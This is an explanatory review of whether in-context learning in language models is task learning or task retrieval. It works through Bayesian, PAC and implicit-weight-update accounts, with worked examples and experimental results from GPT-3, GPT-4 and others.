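# When does in-context adaptation count as learning rather than retrieval?

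## In-context learning and the two explanations of it

In-context learning is the improvement of a language model on a task because of material in its prompt, without any change to the model's weights. For example, if a prompt contains several film reviews labelled positive or negative, followed by an unlabelled one, the model will usually label the new review correctly. The term dates from 2020, and researchers have disagreed since then about whether "learning" is the right word. Some think the model learns the task from the examples, while others think it could already do the task and uses the examples only to identify which of its many abilities the user wants.

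A prompt might contain over a dozen short reviews, each with a verdict, such as "The movie is great. The sentiment is positive", and end with a review whose verdict the model has to supply. The model may have worked out from the examples that praise goes with "positive" and complaint with "negative", but a model trained on the many rated reviews on the web hardly needs examples for that. If the verdicts are replaced with arbitrary symbols, "@" for good reviews and "#" for bad ones, the model has to get the pairing from the prompt, because no convention in the training text ties praise to "@". Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023) tested three families of language models on both kinds of prompt in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, and found that the largest models could do both.

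The symbols force the model to learn, but perhaps very little. A model that can already tell good reviews from bad ones only needs to find out which symbol goes with which group, and with two groups that is a single yes-or-no fact. Everything else can come from training. Pan and colleagues concede that the model may be mapping the pattern in the examples back to concepts it acquired earlier, and that one could call this an advanced form of recognising the task.

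### What stays fixed while a model answers

A language model is a large mathematical function that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its behaviour depends on numbers called weights, or parameters. GPT-3, the OpenAI model in which researchers first studied in-context learning at scale, has 175 billion of them. During pretraining, an optimisation program repeatedly adjusts the weights so that the model gives a higher probability to the token that comes next in an enormous body of text. The model learns to translate and recognise sentiment without anyone having to set these as goals, because both skills help it predict text.

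The prompt is the text a user gives the trained model, and a demonstration is an input-output example of the task within the prompt, such as a review with its verdict. The model answers by running a forward pass, in which the text goes through the network's layers in order and each layer turns the numbers it receives into new ones, called activations. The activations differ from prompt to prompt, but the forward pass doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning, the older way of fitting a model to a task, does change them, and typically takes thousands of labelled examples. Whatever a model gains from demonstrations must therefore be in its activations, and both explanations have to be consistent with this.

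### The GPT-3 paper and its open question

The term "in-context learning" comes from Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3. They described two loops. In the outer loop, pretraining, the model develops a broad set of skills. In the inner loop, which runs within a forward pass and which they named in-context learning, it uses those skills to "adapt to or recognize" the task. They chose the "or" deliberately, explaining in a footnote that they want their terms to stay neutral on whether the model learns new tasks from scratch or recognises patterns from its training.

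The results in "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" give some support to both explanations. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 got 64.3% right with an instruction alone, 68.0% with one demonstration and 71.2% with as many as would fit in the prompt. The demonstrations were other questions with their answers, so they are very unlikely to have taught the model the facts it needed. They probably showed it what sort of answer to give. On another task, the model had to remove random symbols from the middle of a word. Accuracy again rose with the number of demonstrations, and it rose faster in larger models. Ordinary text contains very little of this exercise, so learning is a more natural explanation for this result than retrieval.

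In their discussion of limitations, Brown and colleagues arranged the possibilities on a spectrum. At one end, the training data contain demonstrations just like those in the test. Further along, the model recognises a familiar task in an unfamiliar format, or adapts to a particular style of a general task such as question answering. At the far end, it learns an entirely new skill. They thought that unscrambling words and defining nonsense words were probably near the far end, and that translation clearly had to come from pretraining. They added that it is also unclear how much humans learn from scratch and how much they learn from earlier demonstrations.

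### Locating a task or learning it

Reynolds and McDonell (2021), in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*, objected to the idea in the GPT-3 paper's title that language models are few-shot learners. They argued that the examples serve mainly for "task location in the model's existing space of learned tasks", or task retrieval, rather than instruction. They tested this on translation from French, where a handful of sentence pairs cannot convey a vocabulary and a grammar. Their prompt contained only the names of the two languages, each followed by a colon, and they measured the output by BLEU, a score for overlap with human translations. Adding ten demonstrations raised the score of the larger of their two models from 33.3 to 33.4, and that of the smaller from 23.5 to 24.1. Adding a single demonstration lowered both scores, apparently because the models treated the example as part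 of a continuing story.

So once the prompt made the task plain, ten examples added almost nothing. But this is only one task, and it favours the argument. OpenAI had also reported higher scores with 64 demonstrations in its own format (38.3 and 36.4) than Reynolds and McDonell reached with any prompt. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) provided broader support in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*. They found across 12 models that random labels in the demonstrations barely hurt performance, which counts against the view that the model gets the task from the labels. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, gave a mathematical form to the idea that demonstrations help the model locate a task it already knows. This remains a standard account. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey of theories of language models, describes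 a camp that holds it, and the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains demonstrations as a way to activate the right part of the knowledge in the parameters.

The rival explanation is task learning, in which the model uses the demonstrations to construct a mapping that its weights did not already encode. Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, propose that a network with frozen weights does this by holding a smaller model in its activations and training it on the demonstrations during the forward pass. On this account, the weights store a learning procedure, and its result exists only while the network processes the prompt. The researchers trained transformers, the type of network behind most language models, only on linear functions. Each prompt listed inputs and outputs of one function with freshly drawn coefficients,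 and the network had to predict the next output. Its predictions closely matched those of ordinary least squares, the standard method for fitting a linear function to data.

*Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) proposes gradient descent as another candidate procedure. In *Learning without training*, Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that language models can learn new patterns from examples in the prompt even if those patterns did not appear in training. The experiments on linear functions are much cleaner than any possible with GPT-3, but they show only what a transformer can learn to do when it is trained entirely on such problems. A model trained on web text may or may not do the same.

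Both explanations hold that in-context learning depends on pretraining. In the retrieval explanation, the model learns the tasks themselves during pretraining, while in the learning explanation it acquires a way to learn new ones. They disagree about whether the weights already encoded the particular mapping before the model saw the demonstrations. The answer may differ between translation and a task that uses arbitrary symbols such as "@" and "#", or between a small model and a large one.

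*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review by statisticians, draws the distinction slightly differently. It calls in-context learning "retrieval-based" when the test task was among the pretraining tasks and "true" when the task is new, and it lists the trade-off between the two as an open problem. This definition has the advantage that an experimenter who controls the training data can check it directly. But it classifies tasks rather than the processes a model uses to solve them, and a model might well work out a familiar task afresh.

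### Tasks, priors and support

In this literature, a task is a particular mapping from inputs to outputs, such as the function that doubles a number and adds three. A task family is a set of tasks of the same form, such as all linear functions or all two-way classifications of text. A model's training data can include millions of examples from a task family but none from a particular task in it.

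The remaining terms come from probability. Xie and colleagues use a prompt with the statements that Albert Einstein was German and Mahatma Gandhi was Indian, followed by the unfinished sentence "Marie Curie was". GPT-3 gives the highest probability to "Polish". Suppose that before seeing any demonstrations, a trained model continues a name and "was" with the person's occupation with probability 0.7 and their nationality with probability 0.3. These invented probabilities are the model's pretraining prior.

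Next, "German" appears after Einstein's name in the prompt. Suppose the nationality task would produce that word 50% of the time and the occupation task 1% of the time. Bayes' rule multiplies each task's prior by its probability of producing the word, which gives 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15 for nationality and 0.7 × 0.01 = 0.007 for occupation, then rescales the two results to sum to one. The updated probability, called the posterior, is about 0.96 for nationality. A line about Gandhi that favors nationality just as strongly raises it above 0.999. The examples have shifted probability from one stored task to another without adding a new task.

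The support is the set of tasks with a prior above zero, which in the example has two members. Counting the letters in the person's name is outside the support, and no number of demonstrations will bring it in, because zero times anything is zero. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) starts from the consequence that a model that only reweights stored tasks cannot directly select one with zero prior probability, although it may still perform that task if someone breaks it into steps that are each in the support.

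A task can be in the support without having occurred in training. Akyürek and colleagues drew their coefficients from a normal distribution, which covers every possible linear function, so the exact function in a test prompt was in the support even though it had almost certainly never come up before. (For a continuous distribution, "above zero" refers to probability density, since any single function has probability zero.) Evidence that the model never saw a task is therefore not evidence that the model gave the task no chance, which is much harder to show.

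### Copying from the prompt

A model can also look things up in the prompt instead of in its weights. The Gradient's *In-Context Learning, In Context* describes the best-known mechanism for this, the induction head. This small circuit finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies what came after it. If "Harry Potter" has appeared once, the circuit can continue the next "Harry" with "Potter" without any stored knowledge of the books.

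A looser form of the same trick works on film reviews. *Unveiling In-Context Learning* (2024) gives the test review "I despise this show for its lack of originality" and two possible demonstrations. One is a negative review complaining of a series with derivative content. The other is positive and reads "I adore this show despite its lack of originality". A model that copies the label of the demonstration with the most words in common will get the test review wrong, while a model that copies from the one closest in meaning will get it right. Either model could do the same if the labels were replaced with "@" and "#". Success with arbitrary symbols shows that the answer did not come from the weights alone, but it doesn't show whether the model built a rule or copied the symbol from a similar review.

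Copying is also distinct from recognising the task. In *Unveiling In-Context Learning*, models recognised the task on three datasets, including one of film reviews, without a similar example in the prompt. On two other datasets, similar examples did not help them recognise it.

In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) accept copying as a minimal case of in-context learning. Their example is a model that sees a list of numbers and must reproduce it after a delay. They concede that this hardly seems to count as learning, but a model trained on the task can reproduce lists it has not seen before. The border between copying and learning a task is also not sharp, since nearest-neighbour prediction, a standard method in machine learning, answers with the outputs of the most similar past cases. Akyürek and colleagues compared their network with several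 methods, and nearest-neighbour prediction matched its predictions much less well than least squares did. This suggests that, at least on linear functions, the network was doing more than repeating the outputs of similar examples.

### Why the answer matters

If demonstrations only locate tasks, a model is limited roughly to what it learned in training and what it can build by combining those parts. A user with a private filing scheme or a newly invented notation would then have little reason to expect examples to be enough. If models can learn from the prompt, they are limited by how well they learn from it. *CL-bench* (2026) tests this on 1,899 tasks that need knowledge from the supplied context. GPT-5.1, the best model in its evaluation and since superseded, solved 23.7% of them. This low score shows that a model can have information in its prompt without having learned it, but it does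 not by itself favour retrieval, because the tasks also require the model to apply the new knowledge correctly.

The answer also affects what a test of a model measures. If a few examples reveal an ability the model already had, then a test without them, or with a clumsy prompt, underestimates what the model can do. Reynolds and McDonell make this criticism of GPT-3's published zero-shot scores, which it got without examples. If the examples create the ability, the test without them was accurate, and what the model can do later depends partly on what people put in its prompts.

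## Whether learning requires a lasting change in the model

The simplest test is whether the model's weights change. A prompt leaves them unchanged, and no trace of its demonstrations carries over to the next conversation. By this test the model has learned nothing, however well it answered. Psychologists often impose a similar requirement on animals and people. *Learning in Plants* lists several principles common to definitions of learning, one of which is that the changed behaviour must persist, so temporary fluctuations don't count.

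### Contextual memory as a memo

Xu, Dai and Zhang (2026), in *Contextual Agentic Memory is a Memo, Not True Memory*, give the strongest recent version of this view. Their argument concerns AI agents, which are language models that carry out long jobs and keep notes on past work in an outside database. When a similar job comes up, software fetches the relevant notes and puts them in the prompt. Xu and colleagues compare this to writing a lesson in a diary and having to consult the diary each time, instead of absorbing the lesson and having it everywhere. Every session starts from the same weights, however many notes the agent has collected, so they call the notes a memo. In their view, true memory would need a lasting change in the weights, or in some other trained component, that still works without the notes.

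They add a mathematical argument about cost. Suppose an agent must combine pairs of concepts, and that on pairs missing from its notes the frozen model is right at most a fraction *a* of the time. To reach an overall accuracy of 1 − δ, the notes must cover at least this fraction of all pairs:

(1 − δ − *a*) / (1 − *a*)

With 100 concepts there are 4,950 pairs. If *a* is 60% and the target is 90%, the notes must cover three quarters of the pairs, or about 3,700 worked examples. A learner that changes its weights could need far fewer if the rule for combining concepts is simple. But if the frozen model can infer the rule from its prompt well enough to reach the target, *a* is at least 90% and the bound disappears. So how many more examples the frozen model needs depends on how well models learn in context, which is the point in dispute.

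Xu and colleagues accept that large models can infer from the prompt a rule that was absent from pretraining, and object only that the models lose this ability once the demonstrations are removed. Even the strongest version of the persistence view therefore allows for task learning within a session.

A lasting change in the weights doesn't guarantee that a model has learned anything new, either. Xu and colleagues cite studies in which ordinary fine-tuning mostly altered how a model accesses facts it already held, without changing the stored facts. That change is permanent but closer to retrieval than to learning. Under the persistence test, it would count as learning, while a new rule that a model worked out from its prompt would not. Where and for how long a result is stored matters a great deal to someone building an agent, but it is a separate question from whether the weights already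 encoded the mapping.

### Activations also change

The usual reply is that the weights are not the only part of a model that can change. In the comments under a forum post by JWS (2024), *On the Dwarkesh/Chollet Podcast, and the cruxes of scaling to AGI*, one participant asked why anyone speaks of learning when the weights are frozen. Another answered that training doesn't alter the computer's chips either, only the numbers they hold, and that a forward pass also changes those numbers by producing new activations. By the same reasoning, someone who says that only the activations are learning should also say that when a person retains something for under a minute, only a "transient neural state" has learned it, not the person.

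The reply seems to remove an objection to calling the process learning, but it doesn't give a reason to call it that. Learning needs some state that changes, and activations are such a state. However, every forward pass produces new activations, including one that completes a nursery rhyme from memory.

*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) treats the difference between weights and activations as one of speed, and ranks the parts of a model by how often they update. Attention, the part of a transformer that lets each token draw on earlier ones, is the fastest, and the feedforward layers, which stay fixed after training, are the slowest. The paper describes pretraining as a form of in-context learning whose context is the whole training set. It also compares current language models to patients with anterograde amnesia, who keep their old memories and experience the present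 but cannot form new long-term memories. The comparison describes the practical limitation well, but it doesn't settle whether temporary adaptation counts as learning. If such a patient followed the rules of an unfamiliar card game until the end of the hand, many people would say that the patient had learned the rules and then forgotten them.

### Context as an implicit weight update

Dherin and colleagues showed that the line between weights and activations is less firm than the objection assumes. A transformer is a stack of blocks, and each block has an attention layer followed by a small feedforward network. Let *x* be the token from which the model makes its prediction and *C* the context before it. The attention layer outputs the vector A(*C*, *x*) for that token when the context is there, and A(*x*) when it isn't. The feedforward network then multiplies this vector by its first matrix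 of weights, W. If someone deletes the context, is there a change to W that makes up for the loss? It would have to satisfy

(W + ΔW) A(*x*) = W A(*C*, *x*)

and the smallest change that does so is

ΔW = W [A(*C*, *x*) − A(*x*)] A(*x*)ᵀ / ‖A(*x*)‖²

provided A(*x*) isn't zero. With single numbers in place of vectors this is easy to check. Let W be 2, A(*x*) be 3 and A(*C*, *x*) be 4. With the context the product is 8. The formula gives ΔW = 2 × 1 × 3 / 9 = 2/3, and the new weight of 2⅔ times 3 is again 8. For full-sized matrices ΔW is a column of numbers times a row of numbers, which mathematicians call a rank-one matrix, the simplest kind that isn't zero.

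Real blocks also add their input to their output, so the equivalence needs a second correction, to a vector of constants. Dherin and colleagues checked the result in a ten-layer transformer trained on linear regression. The outputs with the context matched those with altered weights and no context to within about a millionth. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extended the original result to every position in the text, to later blocks and to blocks with layer normalisation, a standard rescaling step.

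The theorem shows that changing the weights by ΔW would give the same output as the prompt, which is much weaker than showing that the prompt trains the model. The model never computes ΔW. ΔW also depends on *x*, so each new query needs its own, whereas a fine-tuned model uses one set of weights for every query. Most importantly, the equivalence holds for any prompt, even the bare instruction "translate into French", and for any weights, including the random weights of a network before training. If an implicit update were enough for learning, an untrained network would learn from any prompt it was given.

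The same caution applies to the claim that these updates follow gradient descent, the standard procedure for training networks. ΔW changes with each token of the context, and Dherin and colleagues write each change as a step that reduces some error. They point out that this is a matter of algebra, because any change G is exactly the gradient step, with step size *h*, for the error function −trace(GᵀW)/*h*.

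Their narrower results are more informative. With a simplified form of attention and weights chosen by hand, the implicit update equals one step of gradient descent on the squared error over the demonstrations. They also took a transformer pretrained on linear functions and fine-tuned its feedforward weights on the examples from the prompt. This explicit update and the implicit one reduced test error similarly and pointed in similar directions. This is evidence of task learning, but it comes from the same simple setting as the experiments by Akyürek and colleagues.

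Dherin and colleagues computed the updates for up to 100 queries that shared a context, then fitted a single fixed matrix to them all. In a one-layer transformer trained on linear regression, this fixed patch approximated the effect of the context on new queries, and the approximation improved as more queries were used in the fit. Saving the patch would make the effect last after the prompt was removed. But if the demonstrations had only selected a stored task, the saved patch would keep selecting that task, which would still be retrieval rather than learning.

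### Three definitions applied to one prompt

Perhaps a definition of learning can settle whether in-context adaptation counts as learning, even though the location of the change cannot. In an invented example, a model marks half of new film reviews correctly without demonstrations, and 90% correctly when its prompt includes sixteen reviews marked "@" for good or "#" for bad.

The best-known definition in computer science comes from Tom Mitchell's 1997 textbook *Machine Learning*, quoted in KDnuggets' *A Concise Explanation of Learning Algorithms with the Mitchell Paradigm* (2018). A program learns from experience E, with respect to a class of tasks T and a performance measure P, if its performance at T, as measured by P, improves with E. Here E is the sixteen demonstrations, T is marking reviews and P is accuracy, so by this definition the model has learned. The definition doesn't mention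 weights, but it leaves open whether "the program" is the model within a single conversation, where performance improves, or the model across separate conversations, where it doesn't.

Mitchell's definition is also very easy to satisfy. Under it, GPT-3's improvement on TriviaQA counts as learning too, although the model almost certainly got none of the answers from the demonstrations.

The psychologists De Houwer and Hughes define learning as a change in how a system behaves toward a stimulus that results from regularities in the system's environment. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research* reports that De Houwer leaves out the mechanism because different systems probably store information in different ways, which makes a definition based on storage hard to apply across them. The model's response to the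 "@" prompt easily meets this definition, because the regular pairing of praise with "@" changes how the model responds to the next review.

Unlike Mitchell's definition, this one doesn't require improvement. If the demonstrations mark praise as "negative" and the model follows them, its accuracy against the true labels falls, but its behaviour has still changed because of a regularity. But such a change could equally come from the model selecting a task it already had.

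Lövdén, Hansson and Voits (2026), in *Learning*, object that a system can learn something without showing it, so the functional definition captures learned behaviour but misses the process behind it. They also reject defining learning in terms of connection weights, which they warn risks being too narrow to work across disciplines. They instead define learning as a system's processing of information from its environment that changes the system's properties, and with them its potential behaviour and its reactions to that information. Whether the "@" prompt qualifies depends on whether activations are properties of the system, which is the same issue as in the argument about changing states.

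### PAC learning from a prompt

The most exact definition is PAC learnability. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework that Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. It asks whether a learner that sees enough random examples will, with high probability, get close to the best achievable accuracy. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, adapted it to frozen models. A prompt contains *k* demonstrations drawn independently from a task, and the model answers a new input with the label it finds most probable. Let L be the probability that this answer is wrong, and let the Bayes error be the lowest error that any predictor could achieve on the task. A set of tasks is in-context learnable if, for every tolerance ε and every failure probability δ, enough pretraining examples and enough demonstrations guarantee that

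L − Bayes error ≤ ε

with probability at least 1 − δ. The required numbers of examples may depend on ε and δ, but the same frozen model has to succeed on every task in the set. Learning is efficient if both numbers grow no faster than a polynomial in 1/ε and 1/δ.

Wies and colleagues then proved that some models meet this standard. They assumed that the pretraining text is a mixture of sufficiently different tasks, each with at least some minimum prior probability. They also assumed technical conditions, such as successive demonstrations being nearly independent. Under these assumptions, the tasks are efficiently in-context learnable.

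The proof works by eliminating rival tasks. If each demonstration is twice as probable under the right task as under a rival, ten of them multiply the odds of the right task over that rival by 1,024. The posterior soon concentrates on one task, and the model answers according to that task, with everything it needs to do so already in place before the prompt.

The guarantee still holds even when the labels in the demonstrations are randomly flipped. A model can therefore satisfy a strict mathematical definition of learning from examples whose labels carry no information. Wies and colleagues conclude that in-context learning, in this setting, is more about identifying a task than learning it. They connect this to the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels do little harm.

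The theorem depends heavily on its assumptions. Every test task is a component of the pretraining mixture, so the model only has to identify it. The distance between any two tasks (their Kullback–Leibler divergence) must also exceed log(1/(*c*₁*c*₂)), where *c*₂ is a minimum probability for every token and *c*₁, which is at most 1, measures how independent the demonstrations are. Two tasks that have the same reviews but swap "@" and "#" are always too close together, because they differ in only one token per example and one token can contribute at most log(1/*c*₂). The theorem therefore covers tasks that a model can recognise largely from the inputs, which is why the labels hardly matter. It excludes the most interesting case, a prompt whose labels carry the only new information. Wies and colleagues leave tasks outside the pretraining mixture as an open question.

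The theorem shows that a process can meet a formal definition of learning and still be task retrieval as defined here. This holds even if, as one could argue, all learning is selection in the sense that ordinary PAC learners also choose from a set of hypotheses fixed in advance. Adrian de Wynter, who holds that in-context learning is learning in the mathematical sense, also uses experiments to find out what kind of learning it is. Such experiments have to vary what these definitions leave out, namely which tasks the weights already encoded and how much of the answer depends on the pairing of inputs with labels.

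## Retrieval and learning as two parts of one Bayesian update

In the example with Marie Curie's nationality, the model had two stored tasks, and the demonstrations moved probability from one to the other. Xie and colleagues extended this idea to pretraining. They suppose that every training document has a hidden concept that governs how it unfolds. A short biography, for instance, tends to go from a name to a nationality to an occupation. To predict the rest of a document, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far. When a prompt lists several names with nationalities, the model uses the same inference to find the concept that the demonstrations share.

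An ideal model's prediction is then an average over all concepts θ:

p(output | prompt) = ∫ p(output | θ, prompt) × p(θ | prompt) dθ

The posterior p(θ | prompt) weights each concept's prediction. After *n* demonstrations, the odds of a wrong concept against the right one equal the prior odds times exp(*n* × *r*), where *r* is the average log-likelihood ratio of the two concepts per demonstration. If *r* settles below zero, the wrong concept's weight approaches zero, as in the proof by Wies and colleagues.

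Prompts don't look much like training documents. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", and such improbable jumps make the evidence for the right concept less clear. Xie and colleagues proved that the prediction still becomes optimal with enough demonstrations, provided that each one adds more evidence than the jumps remove. Longer demonstrations help because more of the prompt is then ordinary text, and both the inputs and the labels provide evidence.

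They tested the theory on small transformers trained on 1,000 synthetic documents (about 10 million tokens) from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number of demonstrations and with their length. When the training data had only one concept, extra demonstrations made no difference. When the prompts came from five new concepts, in-context learning failed. The theory gives no reason to expect success in that case, because it assumes that the prompt's concept is in the prior.

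### Tasks that come in groups

Lin and Lee (2024), in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning*, keep the Bayesian inference but allow variation around each stored task. Like Akyürek and colleagues, they work with linear functions. A task is a list of coefficients *w*, and the output for an input *x* is *w* · *x* plus random noise. But they draw the coefficients from several normal distributions instead of one, so tasks come in groups. Group *m* has a prior weight πₘ, a centre *w*ₘ, a variance τ² around that centre, and its own typical inputs.

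Suppose that a model has learned to predict such data as well as possible. Given a prompt with *k* demonstrations, it works out a posterior over tasks and predicts with the posterior average. Lin and Lee showed that this posterior has the same number of groups as the prior, with new centres and new weights. The new centre of group *m* is

*w*ₘ′ = (I + *k*δS)⁻¹ (*w*ₘ + *k*δ*b*)

where I is the identity matrix, S is the average of *xx*ᵀ over the demonstrations and *b* is the average of *xy*. The number δ is τ²/σ², the variance within a group divided by the variance of the noise in the outputs. The new weight is

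πₘ′ ∝ πₘ × Aₘ × Bₘ

Bₘ = exp(−[‖*w*ₘ‖² − (*w*ₘ + *k*δ*b*)ᵀ (I + *k*δS)⁻¹ (*w*ₘ + *k*δ*b*)] / 2τ²)

Bₘ measures how well the group accounts for the pairing of inputs with outputs. Aₘ has a similar form and measures how well the inputs alone, including the one the model has to answer, fit the group. The prediction is *x* multiplied by the weighted average of the new centres.

Demonstrations re-weight the groups and shift the centre of each one. Lin and Lee call it task retrieval when re-weighting dominates the prediction, and task learning when shifting dominates and the answer depends almost entirely on the demonstrations. Both effects come from a single application of Bayes' rule, so the difference between retrieval and learning is one of degree. If the groups have no width, δ is zero and the centres cannot move. The groups are then a finite list of tasks, as in the experiment with five concepts,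 and only retrieval is possible.

### A worked case with two groups

A case with a single coefficient shows how differently the two effects behave. Let there be two equally weighted groups, centred on *w* = +1 and *w* = −1, each with variance 0.04. The noise variance is 0.25, so δ is 0.16. Every input is 1, which means that the inputs don't favour either group. The demonstrations all have the output 0.4. The formulas reduce to

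new centre = (±1 + 0.16*k* × 0.4) / (1 + 0.16*k*)

odds of the +1 group = exp(0.8*k* / (0.25 + 0.04*k*))

After one demonstration, the odds for the +1 group are exp(0.8/0.29), or about 16 to 1, which gives it a weight of 0.94. Its centre has moved only to 1.064/1.16, or about 0.92.

| Demonstrations | Weight of +1 group | Centre of +1 group | Prediction | Error if the right answer is 0.4 | Error if the right answer is 1 |
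|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.40 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 0.992 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.44 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.9996 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.37 | 0.23 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.37 |
| 100 | above 0.9999 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.04 | 0.56 |

After one demonstration, the model has nearly finished choosing between the groups, but the centre has barely moved. The new centre is a weighted average of the stored value, 1, and the value in the prompt, 0.4. The prompt's weight is 14% after one demonstration, 39% after four and 94% after a hundred. By then the centre of the −1 group has also moved, to 0.32, so the choice of group hardly matters.

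Retrieval comes first here because the groups are narrow compared with the noise. If their variance were 0.0025, a hundred demonstrations would move the centre only halfway to 0.4, while one would still give the +1 group a weight of 0.96. If the variance were 1, a single demonstration would move the centre to 0.52 and leave the weight at only 0.65, so the model would be learning from the start. How much a model retrieves and how much it learns therefore depend on how tightly its training tasks cluster, as well as on the number of demonstrations.

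The prior can make predictions worse as well as better. Lin and Lee compared the ideal predictor with ridge regression, a standard fitting method that uses no information about the groups, on tasks with six coefficients. The ideal predictor was better when there were few demonstrations, but ridge regression was better once there were at least as many demonstrations as coefficients. The outputs in the prompt had no noise, so ridge regression could solve for the function almost exactly, while the ideal predictor still allowed for noise and relied partly on its prior.

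Transformers trained on data of this kind can come close to this ideal. Lin and Lee's ten-layer network nearly matched it, though less closely with more coefficients or more groups. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) applies Bayesian reasoning to pretraining as well. It explains whether a network memorises its training tasks or generalises beyond them as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity.

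### Error that rises before it falls

If the right answer in the worked case is 0.4, the error rises from 0.40 to 0.44 over the first two demonstrations before it starts to fall. With no demonstrations, the model averages the two groups and predicts 0. The first one or two demonstrations shift its prediction towards the centre of the +1 group, which is further from 0.4 than 0 was. Later demonstrations move that centre close enough to 0.4 to undo the increase in error.

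Lin and Lee call this early ascent and prove that it must happen when two conditions hold. The first is that the groups are narrow enough. The second is that relying only on the group the demonstrations favour most, counting both inputs and outputs, would give a larger error than having no demonstrations. The error then exceeds its starting value at some number of demonstrations.

The error can rise much more when the inputs are misleading. In one example, one group has inputs around +1 and a coefficient of −1, and the other has inputs around −1 and a coefficient of +1. The prompt combines inputs around +1 with a coefficient of +1, so its inputs resemble the first group while its outputs follow the second. The outputs in the training data are very noisy (a variance of 4), so the model gives them little weight. A typical demonstration's input multiplies the odds of the wrong group by about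 7.4, while its output divides them by about 2.7. The odds of the wrong group keep rising until there are about 32 demonstrations, and the error rises with them. The error then falls as the centre shifts.

Lin and Lee also found a case in ordinary language. They gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by the same question about a banana. The task was to translate, but the model replied in Korean that bananas are yellow. It apparently retrieved the task of question answering because the input looked like a question.

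Their main evidence from real models is GPT-3's scores on LAMBADA, a test in which the model has to supply the last word of a passage. Brown and colleagues reported 76.2% accuracy with no demonstrations, 72.5% with one and 86.4% with several. Accuracy fell and then rose, as predicted, but the format changed along with the number of demonstrations. GPT-3 continued the passage when it had no demonstrations, but with one or more it had to fill in a blank by giving the missing word after an arrow. The unfamiliar format alone could explain the drop. Brown and colleagues suggested that models perhaps need several examples to recognise the pattern.

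Xie and colleagues saw a similar dip in some of their synthetic data and attributed it to the prompt's distracting structure, meaning the same unnatural jumps between demonstrations. That explanation doesn't require the model to retrieve a wrong task. The wrong answers might show which explanation is right. A model that has retrieved the wrong task should give good answers to some other recognisable task, as GPT-3.5 did with the banana, but we wouldn't expect this of a distracted model. We can't tell which happened from LAMBADA's accuracy figures.

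*When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* (2026) reports a smaller dip. GPT-4o-mini's F1, a score out of 1 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, went from 0.845 with no demonstrations to 0.825 with one and 0.897 with eight. Llama 3.1 8B had no such dip, and a single demonstration raised its F1 from 0.525 to 0.865. The absence of a dip is compatible with Lin and Lee's theorem, which predicts a rise in error only when the prompt favours a group that is worse than the starting guess, so it is not evidence against retrieval.

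### Wrong labels that help and then hurt

The last column of the table shows the error of the same predictions if the user wants the function with coefficient 1 and the demonstrations, with their outputs of 0.4, are wrong. The error first falls from 1.00 to 0.16 after two demonstrations, because even wrong outputs are enough to rule out the −1 group. It then rises to 0.56 after a hundred, as the model learns to match the demonstrated outputs.

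Lin and Lee prove an error bound that behaves the same way. One part shrinks exponentially as the wanted group gains weight, while another grows, at first with the square of the number of demonstrations, as the centre moves towards the wrong function. They call this the bounded efficacy of biased labels. The finding by Min and colleagues that random labels do little harm therefore need not mean that models ignore labels, since their tests stopped at 32 demonstrations and the harm may begin only with more.

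In their clearest test on a language model, published in 2024, Lin and Lee gave GPT-4 an altered form of addition. Each demonstration had two numbers between 10 and 99 and an answer one higher than their sum, with "(?)" in place of the operator, such as 73(?)80=154. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that followed each rule.

| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Addition plus one | Neither |
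|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0 | 0.0 | 75.0 |
| 1 | 63.8 | 1.7 | 34.5 |
| 2 | 66.1 | 4.1 | 29.8 |
| 4 | 50.7 | 39.5 | 9.8 |
| 8 | 20.7 | 75.6 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 14.9 | 83.2 | 1.9 |

With no demonstrations, GPT-4 often replied, reasonably, that it couldn't tell which operation "51(?)36=" called for. With one or two, it usually did ordinary addition, even though none of the demonstrations was a correct sum. By eight, it had mostly switched to the altered rule. The early shift to addition depends on the operator being hidden, because a plus sign would have identified addition without any demonstrations.

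*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (Ye, Jia and Ren, 2025) confirmed this in a later repetition, which gave six open models the same altered rule with the plus sign visible. As demonstrations were added to the prompt, ordinary sums became steadily less common, with no initial rise, and the altered answers replaced them. Llama-3 8B and Phi-4 were nearly perfect with eight demonstrations. No demonstration had the same answer as the test sum, so the models could not have copied it. The switch to the new rule therefore replicates well across models, but the early phase of retrieval appears only if the prompt leaves the task in doubt.

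A fall in accuracy at high numbers of demonstrations doesn't always mean that a model has learned wrong labels. In the tests with Llama 3.1 8B, the score dropped back to 0.553 with eight demonstrations, and *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?* attributes this to the longer prompt. To separate the two explanations, a test needs to compare wrong labels with correct ones at the same prompt length. Lin and Lee did this when they extended the random-label experiments past 32 demonstrations, and found that errors began to rise much earlier with random labels than with true ones. In the addition test, a longer prompt alone wouldn't explain why a growing share of answers follow the altered rule exactly.

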